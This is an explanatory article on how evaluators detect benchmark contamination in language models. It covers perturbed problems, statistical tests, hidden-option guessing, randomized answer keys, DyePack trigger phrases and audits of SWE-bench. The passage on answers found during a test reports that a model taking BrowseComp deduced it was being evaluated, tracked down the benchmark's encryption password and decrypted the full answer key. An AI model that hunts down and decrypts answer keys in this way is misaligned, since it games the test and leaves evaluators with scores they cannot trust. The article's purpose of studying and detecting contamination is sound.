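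In one original problem, three of ten people seated around a table give a presentation, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The altered version puts the presenters in order and requires each to sit beside the next, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12 because it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one. In 20 further attempts, it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Huang and colleagues call this a form of memorization, in which the model applies a learned technique without checking that it fits. But a student who had never seen the original problem could make the same mistake, so it isn't clear evidence that the model had seen it.

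An evaluator can calculate a likelihood ratio for a model giving the original answer to an altered problem by testing models that have not seen the originals. If exposed models give the original answer to 6% of altered problems and unexposed models do so for 2%, one such answer is three times as likely with exposure as without it. When the alteration changes a problem's numbers, unexposed models should give the original answer much less often, so it would be much stronger evidence of exposure.

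MATH-Perturb also has a better comparison group than most contaminated benchmarks. Of its 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers may use freely, and 115 from its test set. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 5.2% of the original test problems. On the simple variants, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively. The two groups were therefore about equally hard for it once the problems had changed, so its 27-point advantage on the original training problems almost certainly came from training on them or on close copies.

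Huang and colleagues then deliberately exposed the models to the original problem and its solution by placing both in the prompt. This helped nearly all models on the simple variants, which supports the idea that changing the numbers removes only part of the benefit of a leak. On the hard variants, it helped with some problems but misled the models on others, and the overall gain was below 5% for most models.

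### Rewritten programming tasks

For code, an evaluator can change the story around a task and keep the computation. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) automates this for HumanEval and MBPP. A language model proposes a setting, such as banking or healthcare. Further steps give each input a meaning in that setting, rewrite the task, and check that the original solution still works. For example, the task of writing a function to split a string into words becomes one of extracting keywords from social media posts.

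To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained small models on leaked benchmark problems. The table shows how often a model solved a problem at least once in three attempts. Each attempt at a rewritten task used a different rewrite.

| Model | Originals | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| The same model after the leak | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| The same model after the leak | 88% | 24% |

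The leak raised scores on the original tasks by 53 to 60 points and slightly lowered scores on the rewritten ones. The models' knowledge of the tasks was evidently tied to the original wording.

A smaller drop is harder to interpret. CodeLlama 13B, which Chen and colleagues had not contaminated, fell from 48% on the original problems to 37% on the rewrites. The originals may have been in its training data, or the rewrites may be harder. The rewrites are often longer, and Chen and colleagues noticed that some contained confusing extra detail. In a manual check, about 5% of the rewrites were inconsistent with the original task, so even a perfect solver could lose a few points. When a weaker model did the rewriting, 17% were inconsistent.

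Chen and colleagues compared models that had not been deliberately contaminated by plotting their scores on the original problems against their scores on the rewrites. Most models lay near a straight line, but on both benchmarks Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored higher on the originals than the line predicts. This is a reason to investigate that model, but among more than a dozen models, one or two will usually look unusual by chance.

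The original solution still solves the rewritten task, so a model that recognizes the task despite its new story can pass by recalling that solution. Small models trained briefly on a leak may not be able to do this, but stronger ones might. If the solution is the standard one, any competent model will pass both versions, whether or not it has seen the original.

Changing a problem's logic would separate recall from derivation better. One HumanEval problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, and its reference solution uses the comparison `<`. If the new version also counts pairs exactly at the threshold, the correct comparison is `<=`, and the old solution will fail a test in which the closest pair is exactly at the threshold. A careless programmer could make the same error, so the evaluator would also need to know how often models that haven't seen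 the original problem make it.

### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned the comparison with other models into a statistical test. They use the word "contamination" for a score that doesn't carry over to similar problems, whatever the cause, so a positive result is a claim about the score and not about exposure. The test has four steps:

1. Score the suspect model and a set of reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison benchmark.
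2. From the reference models, estimate a curve H that converts a score on the comparison benchmark into the expected score on the original. It matches percentiles, so the median score on one benchmark corresponds to the median score on the other.
3. Calculate the effect as the suspect model's score on the original minus H(its score on the comparison benchmark).
4. Repeat the calculation with randomly resampled models and problems to see how much the effect varies by chance.

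In the earlier example, reference models that solve 74% of the rewrites solve 78% of the originals, so H(74%) is 78% and the effect is 80 − 78 = 2 points. Dekoninck and colleagues give a clear example of a model that scores 60% on the comparison benchmark. Its expected score on the original is 37%, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points.

The comparison benchmark determines what the test can find. Reworded items reveal when a score depends on the exact text, and new items in the same style reveal when it depends on the particular problems. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both kinds of items for four benchmarks. They used 20 reference models and a hypothetical one that guesses at random.

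They then trained 61 models on leaked items, 46 of them on the original wording and the rest on paraphrases. With reworded items, ConStat detected 89.1% of the models trained on the original wording. With new items, it detected 98.4% of all 61, compared with 70.5% for the best of five earlier tests, even though most of those tests used thresholds tuned on clean items, an unrealistic advantage. ConStat's estimates also closely followed the true effect, which the researchers knew because they had leaked only half of each benchmark. These detection rates measure how often the test misses a contaminated model, but not how often it would flag a clean model whose training happened to suit one benchmark better than the other.

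Phi-2 is an example of how such an error could arise. It appeared to gain 36 points on GSM8K when Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, for comparison. They suspect that the difference in format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required an immediate choice among options, which probably hurts a small model trained for reasoning more than other models. The correction for difficulty works only if the suspect model responds to the change of benchmark in the same way as the reference models.

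Using new items in the same style, ConStat estimated that Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K was inflated by 8.3 points. Zhang and colleagues had found inflated scores in the same model family with problems written by people, so it is less likely that either result comes from a quirk of the new problems. ConStat also flagged Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where Meta itself had reported contamination.

ConStat measures only how much a model gains relative to the reference models. If the tested model and the reference models have all trained on a popular benchmark and gained the same 4 points, the curve fitted to the reference models already includes that gain, so the test doesn't detect it. That is acceptable for ranking models, but not for judging whether a model has reached an absolute level of ability. ConStat can also miss training on paraphrases that improves performance on the whole benchmark, as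 happened when Olmo 3 trained on duplicates of half of MuSR.

### The CharXiv remix

Developers of current models also use rewritten problems. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes such a check on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched the model's pretraining data for distinctive answers and found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs there as text, although filters had targeted the images.

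Staff then altered 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the series with the second-highest value might be changed to one about the second-lowest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have meaningfully affected its model's score.

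The result is good evidence against a large effect from stored answers, because a model that mostly repeated them would have got the altered questions wrong. It doesn't rule out exposure, which the search had already confirmed for the text. It also doesn't rule out a small effect. With 100 items and scores around 85%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points if the two sets of results are independent. Pairing the items would reduce that error, but an inflation of 2 or 3 points could still go unnoticed.

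All three models may have improved because the altered questions were slightly easier. If a clean model would have gained 5 points, a contaminated model that gained only 2 would still look clean. Reference models known not to have seen CharXiv could show whether the altered questions were easier, but the comparison included none, and the training data of the other two companies' models is not public. The altered questions also use charts from the same papers. A model that had learned a paper's results from its text could answer the old and new questions equally well without reading the chart, so comparing the two scores wouldn't reveal it.

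Anthropic could not use this method for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images from sources such as textbooks and university exams. Many of the images were in the training data, but only a few charts and figures were suitable for making variants of similar difficulty, and these would not have represented the whole benchmark. The company left MMMU-Pro out of its results.

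## Short factual and multiple-choice answers

As with AIME answers, a correct name or date, such as 1989 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, is almost no evidence of where a model learned it, because most models that had never seen the benchmark would give it too. A correct option letter is weak evidence of contamination even when the model knows nothing about the subject, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, which limits the likelihood ratio to 4.

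Where the model learned the fact still matters, because a quiz samples a much larger body of knowledge. A model that learned the date from an encyclopedia has probably learned many other dates there, so its score is a fair estimate of what else it knows. The answer key contains only the facts on the quiz. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts in a subject and has also memorized the key's answers to half of the questions. It will score 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, although it knows only about 60% of the subject.

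*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, searches the web for test questions. It flags a question if the results contain an exact or almost exact copy of it, but not if they contain only the knowledge needed to answer it.

### Repeated questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, made an early measurement of how much repeated questions contribute to scores. They compared the test questions of three factual benchmarks with the benchmarks' own training questions. For 58% to 72% of the test questions, the answer also appeared among the training answers. This overlap is mostly harmless, since an answer such as "India" or "2011" fits many questions. But annotators also compared 1,000 test questions from each benchmark with similar training questions, and found that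 28% to 34% paraphrased a training question with the same answer. Most of these pairs differed by only one or two words.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of the benchmarks, Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
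| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar practice question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying program can use only the practice questions, yet it did as well as BART. Repeated questions account for roughly five sixths of BART's correct answers. However, the differences between columns overstate the effect of repetition, because common answers such as countries and public figures are rarer in the last column. Even FID, which could look up the answers, did much worse in that column.

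Current models train on web text, so the equivalent measurement today is to search that text for benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched internet-scale collections this way, and in a large majority of the contaminated entries it found, both the question and the correct answer appeared verbatim. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched the live web for 513 MMLU questions. It flagged 13.8% of them because the top results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's 8-grams. The correct answer appeared in the top results for 25.3%, so searching for answers alone would have flagged almost twice as many. The paper also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, but it calculated this by multiplying accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by measuring any model's actual gain.

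### Guessing a hidden option

People who write multiple-choice questions have little freedom in choosing the correct answer but a lot in choosing the wrong ones. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, use this to test whether a model has seen a benchmark. They show the model a question, mark the correct option, hide one wrong option and ask for its exact text. One MMLU question asks which of four options is *not* a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers".

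Deng and colleagues first removed questions whose options were easy to infer, such as yes and no, mathematical expressions, or two options with very similar wording. On the remaining MMLU questions, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. Neither exceeded 12% on any of five other benchmarks. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, its rate rose to nearly 100%. The test can detect heavy exposure, but this experiment doesn't show how often it would flag a clean model. Llama 2 13B guessed almost none of the MMLU options, but that may not mean it was clean, because the researchers found that many open models gave the correct answer instead of the hidden one, however the researchers worded the instructions.

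A model that has never seen a question will sometimes guess the hidden option because the other options reveal the pattern. If the visible options are "an increase in supply", "a decrease in supply" and "an increase in demand", most readers can supply "a decrease in demand". Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, ran the test on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still guessed a small percentage of the hidden options, though far fewer than on three public benchmarks.

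This baseline is useful but doesn't match the public benchmarks perfectly. Islam and colleagues kept only short, numerical or mathematical options, which are often easy to infer, and the public benchmarks may contain more options like these. Gemini also wrote the new questions, so it may have guessed some options because it would write the same ones again.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* had no such baseline. It reports that six models showed signs of having memorized an average of 72.5% of its 513 questions. A question counted if the model's guess shared at least half of the hidden option's words, or if the model could restore a word removed from the question. The paper assumes that a model that hadn't seen the question would almost never restore the word. But anyone can complete "At what … does water boil at sea level?", and a model that guessed "a decrease in supply"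 in the example above would match three of the hidden option's four words. The six models reproduced only 14.2% of the hidden options exactly.

The same paper found that DeepSeek-R1 had the most partial matches, 76.6%, but never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. The paper interprets this as a distinctive kind of memorization. A fault in processing the model's output is more likely, since DeepSeek-R1 also answered only 29% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. If the program compared the hidden option with a long passage of reasoning, it would often find half of the option's words there.

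### Changing the options

If a model has memorized only that the answer is C, it will fail when the correct option moves to A. A model that has never seen the test may also do worse when the options are reordered, because many models favor certain positions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reordering on a test in which models choose a word's meaning from a dictionary's list. The list normally starts with the most common meaning, so always choosing the first option is right 61.6% of the time. Random ordering reduced that to 25.2%, but the accuracy of five frontier model configurations fell by only 0.23 percentage points on average. The models weren't relying on position, though a model that had memorized the correct meaning would have done equally well.

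An evaluator can separate exposure from a preference for certain positions by leaving the correct option in place and rearranging only the three wrong ones, which have six possible orders. An unexposed model should be most confident in the published order for about one question in six, and a much higher share would suggest exposure. As with the order of items in a file, this works only if the published order is arbitrary. Question writers often list years or quantities from smallest to largest, and even an unexposed model may be more confident in that order.

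*None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that a model can no longer recognize the correct option and has to reject all the others. A model that has never seen the questions will probably do worse too, since this option is rarely correct in ordinary tests. Some questions also ask for the *best* description, and once the best option is gone, a sensible solver may choose the second best. The test can also miss contamination, because a model that has memorized "1989" from the key and sees only 1987, 1988 and 1990 can easily choose "None of the other answers".

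*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) proposes making the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions and shuffling them. A question about when the Berlin Wall fell might then offer 1989, Mozart, copper and photosynthesis. An uncontaminated model should do better on this version. A contaminated model may improve less or even do worse, because it has memorized all four options as correct answers. However, a model that has memorized which answer belongs to which question will still choose correctly, and an uncontaminated model that already scores 97% can gain at most three points.

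### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys contain mistakes, and a model that has memorized the key should repeat them. A model that knows the subject but has not seen the key should usually give the correct answer instead. Philippov and colleagues tested this after professional lexicographers had changed 211 answers in the key to the word-meaning test. GPT-5.5 had given the lexicographers' answer on 190 of these items and the old key's answer on 5. Claude Fable 5 had matched the lexicographers on 177 and the old key on 17. Philippov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorized the published key.

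The way the researchers selected items makes the evidence weaker than these numbers suggest. The lexicographers reviewed only items on which a panel of models, including GPT-5.5, had disagreed with the old key. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a wrong answer, it would have agreed with the key, making the item less likely to be reviewed. Claude Fable 5's result is more informative because the model came out after the selection, though different models tend to make the same choices. A fairer test would have lexicographers review a random sample of items.

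Unexposed systems can also agree with a wrong key often. ConSeC and BEM, two older systems trained on a separate collection of labelled text, each gave the old key's answer on 79 of the 211 items, or 37%. They may have learned the same labelling habits that led to the key's errors. With these systems as the baseline, if an exposed model repeated a wrong answer 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.60 / 0.37, or 1.6. If only 2% of unexposed solvers made the error, the ratio would be 30.

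### Randomized answer keys

The makers of a new benchmark can write questions that each have several correct answers, then list only one of them, chosen at random, in the published key. For example, a question may ask for a country that borders Andorra. France and Spain are both correct, and a coin toss decides which one goes into the key. A model can learn both answers from an encyclopedia, but not the result of the toss. If every question has two correct answers, a solver that has never seen the key can expect to match it at most 50% of the time, however much it knows.

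Suppose a model matches the key on 120 of 200 such questions, or 60%. A perfect solver without the key would match 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The model's result is 20 / 7.07, or about 2.8, standard deviations above that average. A perfect solver without the key would do at least this well about 0.3% of the time, and one that doesn't know all the facts would do so less often.

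Canonical answers don't weaken this test. A model that always prefers France still matches the key only on questions where the coin flip selected France. Because the key is random, the evaluator can calculate the false-positive rate without modeling how unexposed models behave. The 0.3% rate is for one model. If an evaluator tests 20 clean models and their answers are unrelated, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5%. If all 20 always give the same answers, the chance stays at 0.3%, but a false flag would apply to all of them.

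The test can miss light contamination. If a model has memorized a share r of the key and otherwise picks a correct answer unaided, its expected score is 50% + r/2. A score of 60% therefore corresponds to memorizing about 20% of the key, or 40 questions. A model that had memorized 5% would average 52.5% and reach 60% only about 2% of the time.

The main drawback is that scores become less informative. Two models that know 90% and 80% of the facts will score 45% and 40% on average. This halves the difference between them and increases the random variation, so an evaluator needs almost eight times as many questions to tell them apart as reliably. Benchmark makers can avoid this by keeping a private list of all correct answers, but then outsiders can't calculate the more precise score. Questions with only one correct answer, such as the year of an event, need rewriting before the method works.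 The method also can't help with benchmarks whose true answers are already public.

### DyePack and canary strings

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, leave most of the benchmark unchanged and add questions with deliberately arbitrary answers. The name comes from the dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. The method has four steps:

1. Choose several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!"
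2. Draw an option letter at random for each phrase.
3. Add each phrase to a group of questions and give that letter as the answer to all of them, whether or not it is correct.
4. After release, check for each phrase whether the letter that a model chooses most often is the one drawn.

With K options, a clean model matches each phrase's letter with probability 1/K, even if it always chooses A when unsure. The number of matches among B phrases follows a binomial distribution. With ten options and eight phrases, the probability of seven or more matches is:

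8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁷

Cheng and colleagues tried this with five open models on part of MMLU-Pro, replacing 10% of the questions with marked ones. No model matched more than one of the eight letters before fine-tuning on the test file, and every model matched at least seven after one pass. With a single phrase, two of the five clean models matched by chance, so one phrase isn't enough evidence of contamination.

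DyePack keeps scores more usable than a fully randomized key does. If 10% of the questions in a ten-option test have arbitrary answers, a perfect solver still scores about 91%, and the makers can exclude those questions from the results. Each phrase also occurs in many questions, which gives a model repeated chances to learn the rule. But a developer who notices the phrases can delete those questions and train on the others. The guarantee covers only false positives, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim to detect every contaminated model. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned models directly on the test file, which leaves a much stronger trace than a single copy among trillions of tokens. Like a randomized key, DyePack has to be added before the benchmark is published.

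A canary string is simpler to add because it doesn't change any question or answer. Developers who want to avoid contamination can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. However, a model that reproduces the canary may have seen it on a page without the answers, and copies of the questions may omit it. Philippov and colleagues, who included one in their own benchmark, point out that a canary can reveal only verbatim repetition. A randomized key can reveal exposure through the answers, even if a copied page lacks the canary and has reworded questions.

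### Answers found during the test

Leaked answers can also raise a score when they were not in the training data. In March 2026, Anthropic reported such cases on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that an agent has to answer by searching the web. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 11 questions that the model solved in unintended ways when several agents worked together. According to PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the March report, most of the leaks came from papers and blog posts that contained benchmark material.

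In two runs, the model worked out that it was probably taking a test and looked for the answer key. According to The Decoder, it went through known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified BrowseComp and found the encryption method and password in public code. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

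Searches of the training data and tests for memorization would find nothing in such a case, because the model reads the answer only during the test. The evidence is easy to overlook even in the log of the model's searches. Anthropic's original checks missed some of the unintended solutions, which an improved version found.

Anthropic also measured how much the leaks mattered by blocking the pages and running the 11 questions again. Claude Opus 4.6 still answered 8 correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 answers remained correct. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, a wrong answer the second time doesn't prove that the model had needed the leak. If the 11 questions were as easy as the others, Claude Opus 4.6 would get nine or ten right on average, so 8 is within the normal range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get about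 nine, so its 5 is harder to explain by chance, though the leaked questions may have been unusually hard.

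## Audits of coding models on SWE-bench

SWE-bench consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task pairs an issue (a written bug report or request) with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The patch counts as correct only if every hidden test passes, including tests that failed on the old code and tests that already passed.

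A correct patch doesn't have to look like the gold patch, but some tests require details that aren't in the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset OpenAI published in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 tasks. The company's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails.

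Some tests unintentionally help detect contamination because they require a specific name that the task description doesn't give. A solver that hasn't seen the fix has to guess the name, so passing such a test is much stronger evidence of contamination than passing an ordinary one.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could reword its questions, write the first words of the other model's reply, and adapt to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new task-specific detail the reply contained, and the reply received a contamination label from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked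 the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

The procedure is good at finding memorized material but not at measuring how much there is. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, it could produce 22,500 replies, and the published examples are among the most striking. OpenAI doesn't report the number of strong cases or any results for fixes written after the models were trained. Those results would have shown how often repeated questioning produces a convincing reply from a model that can't have seen the answer.

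The example that looks most impressive shows that Claude Opus 4.5 had learned the source code of Astropy, an astronomy library, but it is almost no evidence that the model had seen the fix for the task. Asked about the task, the model quoted a 13-word inline comment word for word, along with the code beneath it. It had almost certainly memorized the comment, because nobody would compose those words by chance. But the comment was in the source code before the fix, which deletes it, and a model taking the test would see it as soon as it opened the file.

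Gemini 3 Flash's answers are better evidence that a model has seen a fix. GPT-5 gave it only a task ID, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the issue and the gold patch. Gemini named the right file, wrote the correct new pattern for checking usernames and gave the exact line numbers of both changes. The fix is trivial for anyone who has read the issue, but the ID doesn't reveal what the issue is about. Gemini must have learned which change the number belongs to, either from a copy of the benchmark or from GitHub, where the same number identifies the pull request. It reproduced the issue less accurately, paraphrasing the text and including the gold patch's pattern instead of the slightly different one the ticket had proposed.

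The tests for another Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2. At the median rate of 6.9% from the naming experiments described at the start, knowing the name in advance would make a match about 14 times as likely. The true ratio is probably higher, because many solvers wouldn't add a parameter at all. The name likely came from Django's public release notes, which Django programmers ordinarily read, but the notes still reveal part of the answer because the task is set before that release.

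The weakest of the four is a guard clause that GPT-5.2 wrote for django-11451, the task with the highest score in Cross-Context Verification. Given the ID and the last part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 proposed two lines that return early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, and the two lines do match, but GPT-5.2 put them in the wrong place. The gold patch checks for a missing username only after the function has looked for it under another label, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 checked first, so its version would lock out users who log in by email. Many programmers would write the same two lines from the title alone, and the misplacement suggests that GPT-5.2 was reconstructing the fix and had no exact copy to recall.

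OpenAI also ran the procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete gold patch. GPT-5 could have given similar hints on Pro, so its hints are less likely to explain the results on Verified. However, Pro's patches are longer and often cover several files, so a model with the same exposure would be less likely to reproduce one in full.

The examples support OpenAI's claim that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. They don't establish its broader claim that rising scores increasingly reflect this exposure, because they don't show how many solved tasks depended on it. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers do the same.

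### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it matched the path of any file in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 did best, with 76%. On other popular Python projects, such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model exceeded 53% according to the abstract, though the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

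Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also scored the rest separately. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the values in the paper's charts.

| Source of the issues | Tasks | All issues | Issues that don't mention the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| The rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
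| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized particular tasks and are also biased toward SWE-bench's 12 projects. The second conclusion doesn't fit the average scores. If the models knew those projects unusually well, they should score higher on newer issues from them than on issues from other popular projects, but the scores are the same. The 3-point difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is within sampling error, so there is no sign that models were especially exposed to the Verified subset. Scores differ clearly only between old and new issues from the same projects, by 17 points, or about four standard errors.

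A correct file path is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular task, because the issue's text may be enough to identify the file. For instance, a request to change how Django validates usernames points fairly clearly to a file called `validators.py`. If models name the right file for half of the newer issues, exposure can at most double the chance of a correct answer.

In a second test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the gold patch changes and had models rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token runs in Claude 4 Opus's output matched the reference, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. They also checked whether each function was closer to the fixed code or to the buggy code. This is a useful control because familiarity with the project alone should help a model reproduce the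 buggy version too. Claude models' functions were closer to the fixed code on Verified, by up to about 6 percentage points, while on newer issues six of the eight models tested wrote functions closer to the buggy code. Skill at fixing bugs would also bring functions closer to the fixed code, since the issue describes what is wrong, but it should do so on newer issues as well.

In their third test, Liang and colleagues gave models only the code just before a change. The models reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks. Some of these blocks may be single lines that are easy to predict from the preceding code, and the researchers didn't run the test on newer issues for comparison.

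### Fame or exposure

The 12 projects in SWE-bench are among the best known in Python, so a model may know their file names from source code, documentation and error messages without having seen a benchmark task. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, provide a way to check this. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the files that needed changes, first from the issue alone and then with a list of every file in the project. For comparison, they used SWE-rebench, a regularly updated set of tasks, and BeetleBox issues from five well-known projects, including Ansible and LangChain. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

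| Source of the issues | All files found, issue only | At least one found, issue only | All files found, with file list | At least one found, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, in which Claude did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. They consider the ability to find *every* file hard to explain without exposure. But the comparison doesn't adjust for how many files each fix changes. When Claude found one correct file on Verified, it had usually found them all, which suggests that most of those fixes involve a single file. On the other sets it often found one file and missed others, which is more likely when a fix changes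 more files. The columns for finding at least one file therefore give a fairer comparison.

In those columns, the gap between the Verified tasks and the January 2025 issues disappears when the models have the file list. Claude found a correct file for 84% of the Verified tasks and 87% of the January ones, which are newer than the November 2024 training cutoff that Prathifkumar and colleagues give. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% on both. So a model that knows the file names can locate bugs about as well in issues it can't have seen. Much of the gap without the list probably comes from knowing the projects' file names, which a model could have learned from the source code alone.

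Fame can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues found a large drop between old and new issues in the same projects. The models may have seen the old issues and their fixes, they may know older versions of the projects better, or the bugs left in a mature project may be harder to locate. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by testing models on the same projects' old issues that SWE-bench's makers left out. If models did as well on those as on Verified, the benchmark itself wouldn't be the cause, although the models might still have learned the fixes from GitHub. Neither team made this comparison.

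### Anthropic's memorization screen

File-path tests measure what a model knows before it starts work, but not whether a particular patch came from memory. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a screen for that purpose, designed to allow for canonical answers. The screen has four steps:

1. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and gives it a memorization probability between 0 and 1. Signs of memorization include identical code where other approaches were possible and distinctive comments that match the reference. The instructions tell it to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce.
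2. A separate rule flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.
3. Both checks run on every attempt by every model in the comparison. If they flag any attempt, Anthropic removes that problem for all the models.
4. Anthropic repeats the scoring with every threshold for the memorization probability, from the strictest to the most lenient.

The first step asks the auditing model to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. This improves on counting exact matches, which treats a forced one-line fix like a copied comment. But the estimate depends on the auditor's judgment, and Anthropic reports no error rates for it. Anthropic could have measured false positives by running the screen on patches for bugs newer than the model, and misses by running it on a model deliberately trained on the gold patches. The auditor also comes from the same family as the models it judges,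 so it may mistake code that Claude models tend to write for code that any competent solver would produce.

At a threshold of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column shows the smallest lead consistent with that limit.

| Benchmark | Problems | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after screening |
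|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | at least 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | at least 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | at least 20.9 |

The share of removed problems doesn't estimate how many the models had memorized. If three models each make five attempts at a problem, the screen has 15 chances to flag it. With a false-positive rate of 1% per attempt and independent errors, the screen would remove 14% of problems even if no model had memorized anything.

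The flagged problems were harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. If the screen removed 10% of Verified and Mythos Preview's lead there shrank by the full 3.5 points, its lead on the removed problems must have been about 45 points. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern is consistent with the model having memorized some difficult problems that the others couldn't solve. A more capable model would produce the same pattern if its good fixes for hard bugs resembled the gold patches closely enough to trigger false flags.

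In one case that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch, including its exact helper functions. The screen would correctly flag the model's patch as memorized, but the model might have passed without the recall.

### The objection and its simulation

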